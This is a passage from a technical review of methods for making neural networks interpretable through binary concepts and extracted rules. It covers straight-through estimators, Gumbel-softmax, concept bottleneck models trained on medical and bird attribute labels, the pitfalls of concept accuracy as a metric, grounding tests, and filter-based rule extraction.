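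The researchers tested the method on 20 Boolean functions of 6 to 14 literals (yes-or-no inputs). Nineteen were random combinations of AND, OR and NOT, and the last was parity on eight inputs, which is true when an odd number of inputs are true. The researchers had chosen the functions, so they knew what a correct explanation looked like. They trained networks with three hidden layers until the networks reproduced each function perfectly, then extracted rules with an existing method that fits decision trees between neighbouring layers. In one version the trees could split each unit's activation at any value, and in the other only at 0.

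| Network | Any thresholds | Only a threshold at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Not retrained | Accurate | No significant loss |
| Pruned | Accurate | Clear fall in accuracy |
| Polarised and pruned | Accurate | No significant loss |

One threshold per unit was therefore enough to read polarised networks, but not networks that were only pruned. The researchers think this is because pruning packs the same logic into fewer units, so each unit has to distinguish more than two states. Polarisation prevents this but leaves more connections in place.

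The first row of the table limits what the experiment proves, because networks that had not been retrained also tolerated a single threshold. The penalty repaired damage caused by pruning, but the researchers never tried polarisation without pruning, so it is unclear whether an unpruned network would benefit from the penalty. *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (2026) similarly reports that many units in ordinary networks behaved like logic gates after binarisation, even though their raw activations took more than two values. Those networks also exactly reproduced more truth tables than a design whose units were Boolean by construction.

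Retraining did make the rules easier to read. One of the functions was

$$(x_1\wedge x_3\wedge x_5)\vee(\bar x_0\wedge x_2\wedge\bar x_3\wedge\bar x_4\wedge\bar x_5),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or" and a bar means "not". In the original network, the rule for one first-layer unit was a list of five alternatives, each with three or four conditions. After polarisation and pruning, every first-layer rule had one or two conditions, such as "$x_1$ and $x_3$". Yet even in this example one unit in the second layer was not Boolean. The function was true if that unit's activation was above 0.88 or at most −0.99, and false in between.

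When the researchers extracted rules using only 25% of the input combinations, the rules from polarised and pruned networks with a single threshold were more accurate than those from C4.5, a standard decision tree method that does not use the network, in 16 of 19 comparisons. This comparison favours the networks because they had been trained on all the combinations.

On parity, every variant had an accuracy of 50% or lower on unseen combinations. Changing any one input reverses the answer, so each rule has to mention all eight inputs, and a rule that generalises from similar cases will be wrong. Earlier researchers had built a readable parity network by hand that computes the answer in stages, and the same extraction method recovered each stage. Ordinary training did not find that solution. Clinical checklists are much easier than parity, since an extra finding on the seven-point checklist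 can only raise the score.

González and colleagues' penalty pushes a unit towards whichever end is closer. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead uses the annotators' labels to choose the end. For a yes-or-no concept, its penalty pulls the unit towards $+\lambda$ when the concept is present and $-\lambda$ when it is absent, where $\lambda$ is a fixed number. Two images with the same label should then produce nearly the same value, so the unit can carry little information beyond the label.

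### The straight-through estimator

Geoffrey Hinton suggested a blunter remedy in a 2012 online lecture, and Bengio and colleagues named it the straight-through estimator. The unit applies the step function as usual when it computes an answer. During backpropagation, the training program pretends that the step was the identity function, which has a slope of 1:

$$\text{forwards: } h=H(a),\qquad \text{backwards: } \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\leftarrow\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}.$$

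Suppose hairs have switched on the streaks unit, its logit is 0.94, and $\partial L/\partial h = 0.7$, so lowering $h$ would reduce the loss. If we simplify by applying each update directly to the logit with a step size of 0.1, the logit falls by 0.07 each time. The unit still outputs 1 after 13 updates. The 14th takes the logit to −0.04, so the unit outputs 0 and the false finding is removed.

The estimate is biased, meaning that it is wrong even on average. Because $h$ can only be 0 or 1, the relevant quantity is the difference between the loss at 1 and the loss at 0, but the estimator uses the slope at the current value. Bengio and colleagues note that the estimate has the right sign for a single layer of units, but that this is no longer guaranteed when the gradient passes back through several layers. A concept layer is often the only binary layer in its network, so it is close to the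 single-layer case.

Bengio and colleagues tested the straight-through estimator on handwritten digits, in a network where binary units choose which of 2,000 other units to use. The network's test error was 1.39%, the lowest of the seven methods compared. Later results have been less favourable. *MuProp* (2015) describes the estimator as biased but low in variance, and reports that an unbiased method did significantly better on some tasks. *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026) reports that using straight-through in the hidden layer kept test accuracy below about 93%. Accuracy passed 98% with a different estimator in the hidden layer and straight-through only in the output layer.

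Many researchers now switch the estimator off when the logit is far from the threshold. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026), the rule is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\leftarrow\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\cdot\mathbf 1_{|a|\le1},$$

where the last factor is 1 if $a$ lies between −1 and 1, and 0 otherwise. This stops logits from drifting ever further out, but it can also trap a unit that is confidently wrong. Qiao, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks*, treat the upper end more carefully. Above 1 they block only updates that would push the activation higher still, so a mistaken "yes" can come back down. They block all updates below 0.

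*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) gives these rules a common justification. Adding random noise to $a$ before the step makes the unit's average output a smooth function of $a$. Each choice of slope for the backward pass then amounts to an assumption about how the noise is distributed. For example, the rule with $|a|\le1$ matches noise spread evenly between −1 and 1, apart from a constant factor of one half.

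### A smooth stand-in for the step

Another approach is to train with a smooth function that is nearly a step, then swap in the real step afterwards. The obvious candidate is a steep sigmoid, $\sigma(\beta a)$. The steeper it is, the closer it comes to a step, and the flatter its tails become, so the gradient problem returns. Park and colleagues use a function whose tails flatten more slowly:

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_1\tanh(\alpha_0 a)\big).$$

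Its slope at zero is $\alpha_0\alpha_1/4$, but far from zero the slope shrinks like $e^{-2\alpha_0|a|}$, at a rate that depends only on $\alpha_0$. A small $\alpha_0$ with a large $\alpha_1$ therefore makes the function steep at zero and keeps its slope usable far from zero. With $\alpha_0=1.5$ and $\alpha_1=5$, the function is as steep at zero as a sigmoid with $\beta=7.5$, and at $a=2$ its slope is about 220 times the sigmoid's.

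Park and colleagues compared the methods on the same classifier. They measured all the accuracies below with exact 0s and 1s in the last hidden layer. The final column gives the share of activations that were below 0.01 or above 0.99 before rounding.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Near 0 or 1 (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New function | 96.1% | 79.5% | 98.4% |
| Sigmoid, $\beta=10$ | 95.5% | 77.8% | 3.9% |
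| Sigmoid, $\beta=100$ | 95.3% | 78.2% | 73.3% |
| Sigmoid, $\beta=1{,}000$ | 79.3% | 56.3% | 99.7% |
| Straight-through | 94.3% | 74.8% | 100% |
| Median cut after training | 90.0% | 70.7% | not given |

The new function did best. Surprisingly, the gentlest sigmoid lost little when its activations were rounded, even though hardly any of them were near 0 or 1. For this classifier, whether activations fell on the correct side of the threshold seems to have mattered more than how extreme they were. This fits González and colleagues' finding that networks without polarisation could often be read with one threshold.

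The choice of method matters more when more layers are binary. When Park and colleagues replaced the activations throughout the same kind of network, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.6% with the new function, 83.3% with straight-through and 74.5% with the steep sigmoid. In a separate test, however, the new function's gradients vanished in a network with five hidden layers. The units in these experiments had no human labels, so the results concern only the first of the three constraints on a Boolean concept layer, that its values be 0 or 1.

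### Random binarisation

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Transparent Classification with Multilayer Logical Perceptrons and Random Binarization*, faced the same problem with weights instead of activations. In their network, each unit is a rule, and a weight of 1 or 0 records whether an input belongs to it. During training the weights can take any value in between. A unit that requires all its inputs to be present computes

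$$\prod_j\big(1-w_j(1-h_j)\big).$$

Under this formula, a late threshold can reverse a unit's output through many small, individually reasonable changes to its weights. Suppose the unit has ten inputs, each with a weight of 0.3. If all ten are absent, its output is $0.7^{10}$, or about 0.03, which is effectively "no". A threshold of 0.5 turns all ten weights into 0, so the rule has no conditions left and the output is always 1.

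Random binarisation exposes the network to rounding while it can still adapt. At each stage, the training program picks a random share $P$ of the weights, rounds them to 0 or 1 and holds them fixed:

$$\tilde w_j=\begin{cases}\mathbf 1_{w_j>0.5} & \text{with probability } P\\ w_j & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

It updates only the remaining weights. After a while it restores the rounded weights to their earlier values and picks a new set to round. This trains each weight to work with others that are already 0 or 1, and no gradient has to pass through the rounding step.

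On 12 standard data sets, a network trained without random binarisation had an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that counts every class equally) of 84.4. Rounding that network's weights cut the score to 47.3. Rules from networks trained with random binarisation scored 87.0. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement over the unrounded network to less overfitting, because rounding a weight to 0 temporarily removes a connection. In tests on one of the data sets, rounding 70% to 90% of the weights during training worked well for deeper networks. Rounding fewer left too large a gap between the network and its rounded version, and rounding nearly all of them left too few free to learn.

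A concept layer needs binary activations but not binary weights. Contreras, Marini and colleagues (2022) therefore binarise only the activations in *A DEXiRE for Extracting Propositional Rules from Neural Networks via Binarization*. They warn that networks may lose accuracy, especially when both activations and weights are binary.

### Drawing samples

Instead of cutting a probability at 0.5, a unit can treat it as the bias of a coin and output 1 with probability $p=\sigma(a)$. Each single output is still 0 or 1, but the average loss, $pL(1)+(1-p)L(0)$, changes smoothly with $a$. Here $L(1)$ and $L(0)$ are the losses when the unit returns 1 and 0. The gradient of the average is

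$$p(1-p)\big(L(1)-L(0)\big).$$

Computing this directly would require running the rest of the network with every combination of outputs. Bengio and colleagues proved that $(h-p)L$, which needs only the drawn output, is correct on average. For example, if $p=0.4$ and the loss is 0 when the unit returns 1 and 1 when it returns 0, the true gradient is $0.24\times(0-1)=-0.24$. The estimate is 0 when the unit returns 1 and −0.4 when it returns 0, which happens 60% of the time, so the average is also −0.24.

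But no single draw gave the right figure, and with many units this noise can slow learning badly. Subtracting a constant from the loss reduces the noise without changing the average. In this example the best constant is 0.4, and both draws then give exactly −0.24. With many units, each estimate also contains noise from the other units' draws, which no constant can remove. In the experiment on handwritten digits, this unbiased method had a test error of 1.89%, worse than the biased straight-through estimator.

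Gumbel-softmax sampling makes the sample itself smooth. For a yes-or-no unit, the program draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$\tilde h=\sigma\left(\frac{a+\ln u-\ln(1-u)}{\tau}\right),$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how close the result is to 0 or 1. The randomness enters only through $u$, which does not depend on the weights, so gradients can pass through $a$ in the normal way. A probability of 0.4 corresponds to $a=-0.405$. If $u$ is 0.7, the numerator is 0.442, and $\tilde h$ is 0.61 at a temperature of 1, 0.71 at 0.5 and 0.99 at 0.1. The numerator is positive whenever $u$ exceeds 0.6, which happens 40% of the time, so rounding $\tilde h$ gives a 1 with exactly the intended probability.

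A low temperature brings back the flat slopes of the step function, and a high one produces samples that are far from Boolean. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.5 during training. It also combines the method with straight-through estimation, so the label predictor receives the rounded sample and the gradient comes from the smooth one.

### Summing over the possible findings

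The most direct remedy for the lesion with three uncertain findings is not to settle on one pattern at all. The model applies its rule to every possible pattern and weights each answer by the pattern's probability. If the findings are independent, this gives

$$P(y=1\mid x)=\sum_{c\in\{0,1\}^K} f(c)\prod_{i=1}^K p_i^{c_i}(1-p_i)^{1-c_i}.$$

For the lesion, $f(c)$ is 1 if the pattern contains at least one finding and 0 if it contains none:

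| Findings present | Number of patterns | Probability of each | Total | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.216 | 0.216 | Clear |
| One | 3 | 0.144 | 0.432 | Flag |
| Two | 3 | 0.096 | 0.288 | Flag |
| Three | 1 | 0.064 | 0.064 | Flag |

The probabilities of the patterns that the rule flags add up to 0.784, which is correct. Thresholding kept only the first row, because "none" is the most likely single pattern.

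The sum also solves the training problem because it changes smoothly with the probabilities. Raising the first finding's probability from 0.40 to 0.41 raises the answer by $0.01\times0.6\times0.6=0.0036$. Park's training loss for a standard concept bottleneck model uses this sum. The first term of the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the sum assigns to the correct diagnosis. If this lesion should be flagged, that term is $-\ln 0.784$, or about 0.24. A second term penalises errors in the individual findings.

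The concepts remain hard because $f$ receives only 0s and 1s, but the final figure also depends on the probabilities. If each finding had a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.4, the figure would be 0.271. A screen with only the most likely value of each finding would show "absent" three times in both cases, so a doctor would also need to see the probabilities to follow the model's reasoning.

The number of patterns doubles with each added finding, so the full sum is easy to compute for the seven-point checklist but infeasible for the 112 bird attributes. Some rules have shortcuts, such as the formula $1-(1-p)^3$ for "at least one". Otherwise the model can sample some patterns and average the answers. Ten samples for the lesion would estimate the true value of 0.784 with a standard error of 0.13, and a hundred would reduce the error to 0.04.

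The 0.784 figure also depends on the findings being independent. If the three findings always appeared together, the probability of at least one would be only 0.4, and clearing the lesion would be the better guess. Park's own model therefore replaces the simple product with probabilities that account for findings that tend to occur together.

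## How a unit is tied to a human category

Binarisation only guarantees that a unit returns 0 or 1. To make 1 mean "streaks", researchers compare the unit's output with a label for streaks on each training image and penalise the difference. How well this works depends on how heavily they weigh this penalty against errors in the diagnosis, and on where the labels came from. Even a unit that matches its labels may be responding to something other than streaks in the image.

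### The concept loss

For yes-or-no concepts the usual penalty is binary cross-entropy, which Wang, Hou and Chen (2024), in *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis*, use for skin findings. For one image with $K$ concepts it is

$$L_C=-\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big[c_j\ln\hat p_j+(1-c_j)\ln(1-\hat p_j)\big],$$

where $\hat p_j$ is the predicted probability of concept $j$ and $c_j$ is its label. If the concept is present, only the first term counts, and if it is absent, only the second does.

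The mole from the first section had predicted probabilities of 0.91, 0.72 and 0.08. Suppose a dermatologist has labelled the pigment network present and the other two findings absent, having recognised the apparent streaks as hairs.

| Finding | Predicted | Label | Penalty | Push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical network | 0.91 | 1 | 0.09 | Up, 0.09 |
| Irregular streaks | 0.72 | 0 | 1.27 | Down, 0.72 |
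| Blue-white veil | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | Down, 0.08 |

The last column is the gradient for each logit, which for this loss is $\hat p_j-c_j$. The false finding accounts for most of the penalty and gets by far the largest correction. For graded findings, such as the ten in the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues instead penalise the squared difference between the predicted and true grades.

### Independent, sequential and joint training

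A concept model also has to learn the diagnosis. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of combining the two tasks. With $L_Y$ for the diagnosis loss and sums over the training images, they are:

- Independent: $\hat g$ minimises $\sum L_C(g(x),c)$, and $\hat f$ separately minimises $\sum L_Y(f(c),y)$.
- Sequential: $\hat g$ is the same, but $\hat f$ minimises $\sum L_Y(f(\hat g(x)),y)$.
- Joint: $\hat f$ and $\hat g$ together minimise $\sum\big[L_Y(f(g(x)),y)+\lambda L_C(g(x),c)\big]$.

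Unlike independent training, sequential training trains the label predictor on the concept predictor's actual output, so if the streaks unit often responds to hairs as if they were streaks, the label predictor can give that unit less weight. The diagnosis does not influence what the units mean in either scheme.

In joint training, the diagnosis loss also changes the concept units, and the weight $\lambda$ on the concept loss controls how much. Suppose a hairy mole without streaks is a melanoma, and the diagnosis loss pushes the streaks logit up with a strength of 0.3 because "streaks" would make the diagnosis more confident. The concept loss pushes the logit down with a strength of $0.72\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$ the logit falls, as it should. When $\lambda$ is below about 0.42, the logit rises, and the unit learns to return "streaks" for hairs on a melanoma.

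As $\lambda\to0$, the network becomes an ordinary one that ignores the concept labels, and $\lambda\to\infty$ gives sequential training. Koh and colleagues picked the value with the best task accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high, which was 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds. The bird value is less lax than it looks because the penalty is a sum over 112 attributes, which gives the average attribute loss a total weight of 1.12. However, the species loss can easily outweigh the loss for any single attribute.

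In their experiments, the choice of scheme barely affected concept error. *Learning Concept-Driven Logical Rules for Interpretable and Generalizable Medical Image Classification* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a much worse case. On blood cells, a baseline that passed on binary concepts had a concept accuracy of 64.5%, compared with 95.2% for a standard soft model, yet it still classified 98% of the cells correctly. One possible explanation is that the classification loss had trained the units to encode cell type in a way that no longer matched their concept names.

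### Labels from experts

Medical labels are expensive because only specialists can supply them. *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) uses 48 terms that dermatologists use to describe skin, such as "plaque", "ulcer" and "telangiectasia" (small visible blood vessels). One dermatologist with six years' experience marked which terms applied to each of 3,230 photographs from one collection and 656 from another. The terms apply to many diseases, whereas earlier skin datasets covered only the signs of melanoma.

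A second dermatologist checked 323 of the photographs and agreed with 1,056 of the 1,082 ticks, or 97.6%. But the checking screen displayed only the concepts the first dermatologist had ticked, so the check could catch false findings but not missed ones. Two more dermatologists labelled 956 photographs from scratch, and their labels matched the originals 94% of the time. If the 94% covers all 48 boxes on the form, it is weak evidence that dermatologists agree on which findings are present. The photographs in the first check had an average of 3.3 ticks each, so someone who left every form blank would match about 93% of the boxes.

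Many of the concepts are also rare. "Burrow" and "blue" each appear in five of the 3,230 photographs, and only 22 of the 48 appear in 50 or more. Daneshjou and colleagues found that simple concept detectors stopped improving at about 50 examples, and they used only those 22 concepts in their experiments.

In *WBCAtt*, Tsutsui, Pang and Wen (2023) labelled 11 attributes on 10,298 images of five types of white blood cell. The attributes include the shape of the nucleus, the colour of the granules and the presence of vacuoles (small holes in the cell body). Students labelled the images, researchers checked every one, and pathologists helped settle the unclear cases. When different annotators repeated the process on 1,000 images, 96.1% of the labels matched.

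Tsutsui, Pang and colleagues (2026) corrected these figures for chance agreement in a follow-up, *WBCAtt+*. The corrected score, kappa, was 0.79 for cell size and at least 0.86 for every other attribute, well above most of the figures for dermatologists looking at moles. The correction matters most for attributes with few possible values. Annotators agreed on about 90% of images for both cell size and nucleus shape, but nucleus shape had a higher kappa, 0.88, because chance agreement is less likely with its six possible values than with cell size's two.

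The labelling tool showed the annotators each cell's type. Annotators who know that a cell is a lymphocyte expect a round nucleus, so they will tend to agree on its shape even when the image is unclear. The attribute labels may therefore partly reflect the classification they are meant to explain.

### Labels from averages

Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning with Class-Level Priors for Interpretable Medical Diagnosis*, replace concept labels for individual images with a table of priors, which gives the share of images in each class that have each concept. For blood cells, which they describe with 29 yes-or-no concepts, the table has 145 numbers, while labeling every image would require about 300,000 labels.

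For each training image, the program draws a made-up list of concepts from the priors for the image's class. In the melanoma data, the prior for an atypical pigment network is 0.97, so the list for a melanoma nearly always includes one. The model uses the list to emphasise some of its features, then predicts the concepts. One part of the loss compares the average prediction for each class with the prior. The average prediction for an atypical pigment network in melanomas was 0.97 with this part of the loss and 0.00 without it. After training, the model needs only the image.

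The method did much better than four vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text and can score any concept described in words. F1, the second figure in each pair below, gives more weight than accuracy does to findings that are present.

| Source of concept values | Blood cells (accuracy / F1) | Moles (accuracy / F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for each image | 95% / 89% | 84% / 75% |
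| Class-level priors | 90% / 79% | 74% / 69% |
| CLIP | 41% / 41% | 57% / 33% |
| SigLIP | 58% / 5% | 61% / 25% |
| BioMedCLIP | 56% / 12% | 62% / 44% |
| ConceptCLIP | 48% / 26% | 59% / 39% |

Priors don't distinguish between images of the same class. A unit that recognises melanoma and then returns "atypical network" satisfies a prior of 0.97 almost perfectly without detecting a network. It will also be right about nearly all melanomas, so its concept score will be high. It fails on the unusual melanoma with a normal network, the case where a doctor would most want to know what the model had detected. This shortcut is especially easy with blood cells, because some attributes nearly define a cell type. For example, the correlation between being a lymphocyte and having a nucleus that fills most of the cell is 0.91.

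### Scores from vision-language models

Nahiduzzaman and colleagues suggest that the vision-language models did badly because they were trained on too little medical data. That can't be the whole explanation, since BioMedCLIP and ConceptCLIP, which are biomedical models, did no better on blood cells than the general ones.

CLIP turns an image and a phrase into two vectors, and the concept score is the cosine similarity between them. Liu, Lin and Tang (2026), in *Local–Global Aware Concept Bottleneck Models for Interpretable Image Classification*, argue that these scores are unreliable for concepts in small regions because CLIP is trained to match whole images to whole captions. In the paper's bird examples, concepts that were clearly present scored below 0.3, and their scores hardly differed from those of absent concepts.

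To spread the scores apart, some researchers multiply them by 100 and apply a softmax, which turns them into shares that add up to 1. A larger share for one concept then means less for the others. Suppose a bird has a white head and grey wings, and CLIP scores the white head 0.29, grey wings 0.26, red wings 0.25 and a black head 0.24. The softmax gives the white head 93% and the grey wings under 5%, although the bird has both. The same problem would arise for a mole with both an atypical network and streaks.

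Hu, Lai and colleagues, in *Towards Multi-dimensional Explanation Alignment for Medical Classification*, avoid competition between concepts by giving each one its own threshold test. GPT-4V, a language model that also accepts images, proposes the findings for each disease. BioViL, a vision-language model for medicine, then compares each finding with every location in the image. The program labels a finding present if its average similarity over the image exceeds a threshold. Averaging can hide small findings. On a grid of 49 locations, a nodule that scores 0.9 in two of them and 0.3 everywhere else averages 0.32, barely above the 0.30 of an image with no nodule. The researchers checked a tenth of the automatic labels against expert annotations.

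### Why concept accuracy flatters rare findings

Most concepts are absent from most images, so a model can have high concept accuracy while missing nearly all the concepts that are present. On skin photographs labelled with SkinCon concepts, the standard concept bottleneck model of Gao and colleagues had a concept accuracy of 91.4% but an F1 score of only 59.4%. On blood cells, its concept accuracy was 95.2% and its F1 score was 91.7%.

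For a single finding,

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of images in which the model correctly detects the finding, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of misses. Correct "absent" answers don't count.

Telangiectasia appears in 100 of the 3,230 SkinCon photographs. Compare a unit that always returns "absent" with one that detects 40 of the 100 cases and raises 60 false alarms:

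| Unit | Detected | Missed | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "absent" | 0 | 100 | 0 | 96.9% | 0% |
| Detects some | 40 | 60 | 60 | 96.3% | 40% |

The useless unit has the higher accuracy. Based on the image counts in SkinCon, a model that always predicted "absent" would be right about 93% of the time over all 48 concepts, or about 87% over the 22 common ones. A model with 91.4% accuracy could therefore still be very poor at detecting concepts.

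Even the F1 of 59.4% may overstate performance. Researchers sometimes average the F1 for "present" with the F1 for "absent", as Tsutsui and colleagues did for blood cells. If Gao and colleagues did the same, the unit that always predicts "absent" would score 49%, the average of 0% for "present" and 98% for "absent".

Accuracy also hid differences between their models. Their own rule-based model had the highest concept accuracy on skin, 92.8%, but its F1 was 52.4%, seven points below the standard model's. When they tested the standard model on photographs from a collection it had not seen, its concept accuracy fell by less than one point and its F1 by more than six.

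Another measure is the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random image with the finding above a random image without it. A unit that gives every image the same score has an AUC of 50%, however rare the finding. On SkinCon, the model of Wang, Hou and Chen had a concept accuracy of 91.4% and an AUC of 82.1%. It ranked images moderately well, which one could not infer from its accuracy alone.

### Swapping one attribute

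A better score still doesn't show that a unit responds to the finding it is named after. One way to test this is to change only that finding in the image. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) did this with birds, using the attributes on which most concept bottleneck models are trained.

When asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown, an image generator drew an ordinary blue jay. The researchers therefore generated two images in parallel from the same random noise, one of a blue jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown. At each step they averaged the two images wherever these were similar, loosening this link towards the end. The second image pulled the first towards a yellow crown and was then discarded. For each pairing of bird and attribute, they made 500 images, kept the 50 on which a separate model was most confident that the new attribute was visible,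 and had people check samples. The final set has 38,400 images covering 768 pairings.

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) uses this set for the first of its two measures of grounding, which has two parts. $S^+$ is the share of images in which the model detects the new attribute, here the yellow crown. $S^-$ is the share in which it correctly does not detect the old one, the blue crown. The table gives $S^+$ and, for easier comparison, $100\%-S^-$, the share in which the model still detects the blue crown.

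| Model | Concepts | New attribute detected | Old attribute still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | Soft | 28% | 39% |
| Concept embedding | Soft | 33% | 48% |
| Minimal bottleneck | Soft | 33% | 41% |
| Autoregressive | Hard | 34% | 50% |
| Stochastic (global) | Hard | 31% | 49% |
| Stochastic (amortised) | Hard | 34% | 48% |

Both papers compare the first result with the 50% expected from coin flips. That comparison is a little harsh, because most attributes are absent from most birds and a conservative unit will usually return "absent". The comparison between the two columns is more damning, because every model detected the missing attribute more often than the visible one. Hard concepts did not help, so forcing a unit to return 0 or 1 does not make it respond to the right part of the image.

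Two checks make it less likely that the generated images confused the models for unrelated reasons. People identified the new attribute in 94% of cases, and Bader and colleagues used only species that an ordinary bird classifier had recognised in 20 out of 20 generated pictures. The models may have had trouble because the birds were recognisable.

### Memorised species

Given the image of the blue jay with a yellow crown, the standard model returned exactly the attributes it had learned for blue jays. The training labels make this more likely, because all images of a species have the same 112 labels, even when a branch hides the wing. The original bird annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were annotated as having black wings, every crow got the label "black wings".

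A network can then reduce the concept loss to zero by recognising the species and returning its list of concepts, without having to learn where a crown is. The shortcut doesn't show up in the usual test, because the test birds belong to the same 200 species and have the same lists. A model can therefore have a concept accuracy of about 95% and still miss a clearly visible yellow crown.

Bader and colleagues tried to fix this by using the original labels for each image, but detection of the new attribute fell from 41% to 33% with independent training and from 34% to 27% with joint training. One likely reason is noise in the image labels, which agreed with the species lists only 57.5% of the time for the 17 attributes they examined. Another is that real blue jays have blue crowns. Even with perfect labels, crown colour would still be tied to species in the training photographs, so a network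 could use one to predict the other.

Vision-language models show a milder form of the same problem, although they were never trained on the species lists. Bader and colleagues asked them to choose one attribute from a group, such as the possible crown colours. The best model chose the new attribute 47% of the time, compared with 9% for chance and 92% for people. The models chose the old attribute 18% to 27% of the time. So memorised lists are probably the main cause in concept bottleneck models, but an ordinary association between a bird and its usual colours is enough to cause errors.

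This risk is lower for knee X-rays, because each X-ray is labeled individually and two knees with the same arthritis grade can have different findings. Blood cells are more like the birds, because many of their attributes follow from the cell type.

### Where the heat map falls

The second measure in *CBM-Bench* is the Energy Pointing Game. It requires a heat map $A_k$ of the pixels that raised the score of concept $k$, and a mask $M_k$ that is 1 inside the region where the concept appears and 0 elsewhere. The score is the share of the positive heat that falls inside the region:

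$$\mathrm{EPG}_k=\frac{\sum_{h,w}M_k(h,w)\,\max(A_k(h,w),0)}{\sum_{h,w}\max(A_k(h,w),0)}.$$

If a heat map for "streaks" has 50 units of positive heat and 15 of them fall on the streaks, the score is 30%. Alshami and colleagues calculated this score with three heat-map methods, on birds and on two collections of everyday objects and animals with labelled parts. The ranges cover the same six models as before.

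| Heat map method | Birds | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26–40% | 11–17% | 6–7% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 53–68% | 20–23% | 8–10% |
| Input × gradient | 22–29% | 11–12% | 5–6% |

The parts in Pascal-Part are small, so its low scores are less alarming than they look. If heat were spread evenly over the image, the score would equal the share of the image that the part covers. A score of 6% would therefore be poor for a part that fills a tenth of the image but quite good for one that fills a hundredth. Grad-CAM's map is also coarse, normally only 7 by 7 cells for the type of network in these tests, so heat from a part smaller than one cell inevitably spills over the part's edges.

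The result also depends on the heat-map method. On birds, most of the heat falls inside the right region with Guided Grad-CAM, but outside it with Grad-CAM and input × gradient. The methods also rank the models differently. On birds, the ranking from input × gradient had a correlation of −0.03 with each of the other two rankings, and on Pascal-Part its correlation with the Grad-CAM ranking was −0.37. These scores therefore can't be used to rank models, and the swap test is stronger evidence of poor grounding because it needs no heat maps.

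A locality test also has to use the right region. Tsutsui and colleagues show a large white cell that their model classified as small while its heat map highlighted a neighbouring red cell, which they count as a mistake. But they define a large cell as one more than twice as wide as the red cells around it, so a model would have to use both the white cell and its neighbours to judge size correctly.

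### Attempts at repair

One idea is to stop concepts from sharing features. Wang, Hou and Chen give each concept its own small layer, an adapter, which extracts the relevant information from a shared description of the image. They report better concept detection than competing models. But separation alone doesn't ensure that a unit responds to its concept. Bader and colleagues also tested a model that learned each bird attribute separately, and it detected the new attribute in only 0.4% of images. It never detected the old one, so its units seem to output "absent" by default.

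Liu and colleagues score concepts on patches of the image instead of the whole image, hide regions to find out which concepts depend on them, and use a separate object detector to choose between similar concepts. Their method needs no extra training of CLIP, but all six of their test sets consist of everyday images such as birds, flowers and food.

Tsutsui and colleagues outlined the nucleus, cell body, vacuoles, platelets and red cells in all 10,298 blood-cell images. These masks make locality tests possible on medical images. The researchers also used the masks to build a model that divides an image into parts, encodes each part separately and combines the results to predict the attributes. The model recognised attributes better than their baselines, but it predicts every attribute from the same combined description, so the unit for nucleus shape can still use the colour of the cell body.

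A stricter approach would make comparisons within a class, as Farhadi and colleagues did for wheels. It would compare monocytes that have vacuoles with monocytes that don't, so recognising a monocyte would not help the network detect vacuoles. This works only if a class includes cells with and without the feature. It could not teach a network to recognise red granules separately from eosinophils, because red granules distinguish eosinophils from other cells.

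## How predicates are drawn out of a trained network

The methods described so far start from a list of concepts and train units to match it. Researchers can instead take a network trained only on diagnoses, look for parts of it that already behave like predicates, and name those parts afterwards. Nobody has to label findings before training, and the resulting predicates reflect what the network learned, though some of what it learned may not match any named concept.

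### From filters to rules

Methods usually draw predicates from the last convolutional layer of an image classifier. A convolutional layer slides small pattern detectors, called filters or kernels, across the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, its feature map, with large values where its pattern occurs. Filters in late layers tend to respond to objects and their parts, while early ones respond to edges and textures.

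Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, turn each filter into a predicate. They add up the absolute values in its feature map $A_k(x)$ and compare the total with the filter's average total over the $n$ training images:

$$b_k(x)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } \|A_k(x)\|_1>\theta_k\\0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad \theta_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|A_k(x_i)\|_1.$$

If a tiny feature map holds the values 0, 3, 1 and 0, its total is 4. With an average of 2.5, the filter counts as true for that image. (ERIC writes false as −1, which makes no difference to the rules.)

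A decision tree then learns to predict the network's answer from these truth values. Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf becomes a rule, and the program merges rules where it can. For example, if "A and B" and "A and not B" both lead to "street", it replaces both with "A".

The researchers named the filters only after extracting the rules. For each filter in the rules, they looked at the ten training images that activated it most and chose a label by eye. One filter responded to crowds, another to cars and another to bends in the road. With these names, one of the rules became "crowd and no grass, therefore street". This is not a general definition of a street, but the network was trained only on images of streets, desert roads and forest roads, and crowds are rare on the last two.

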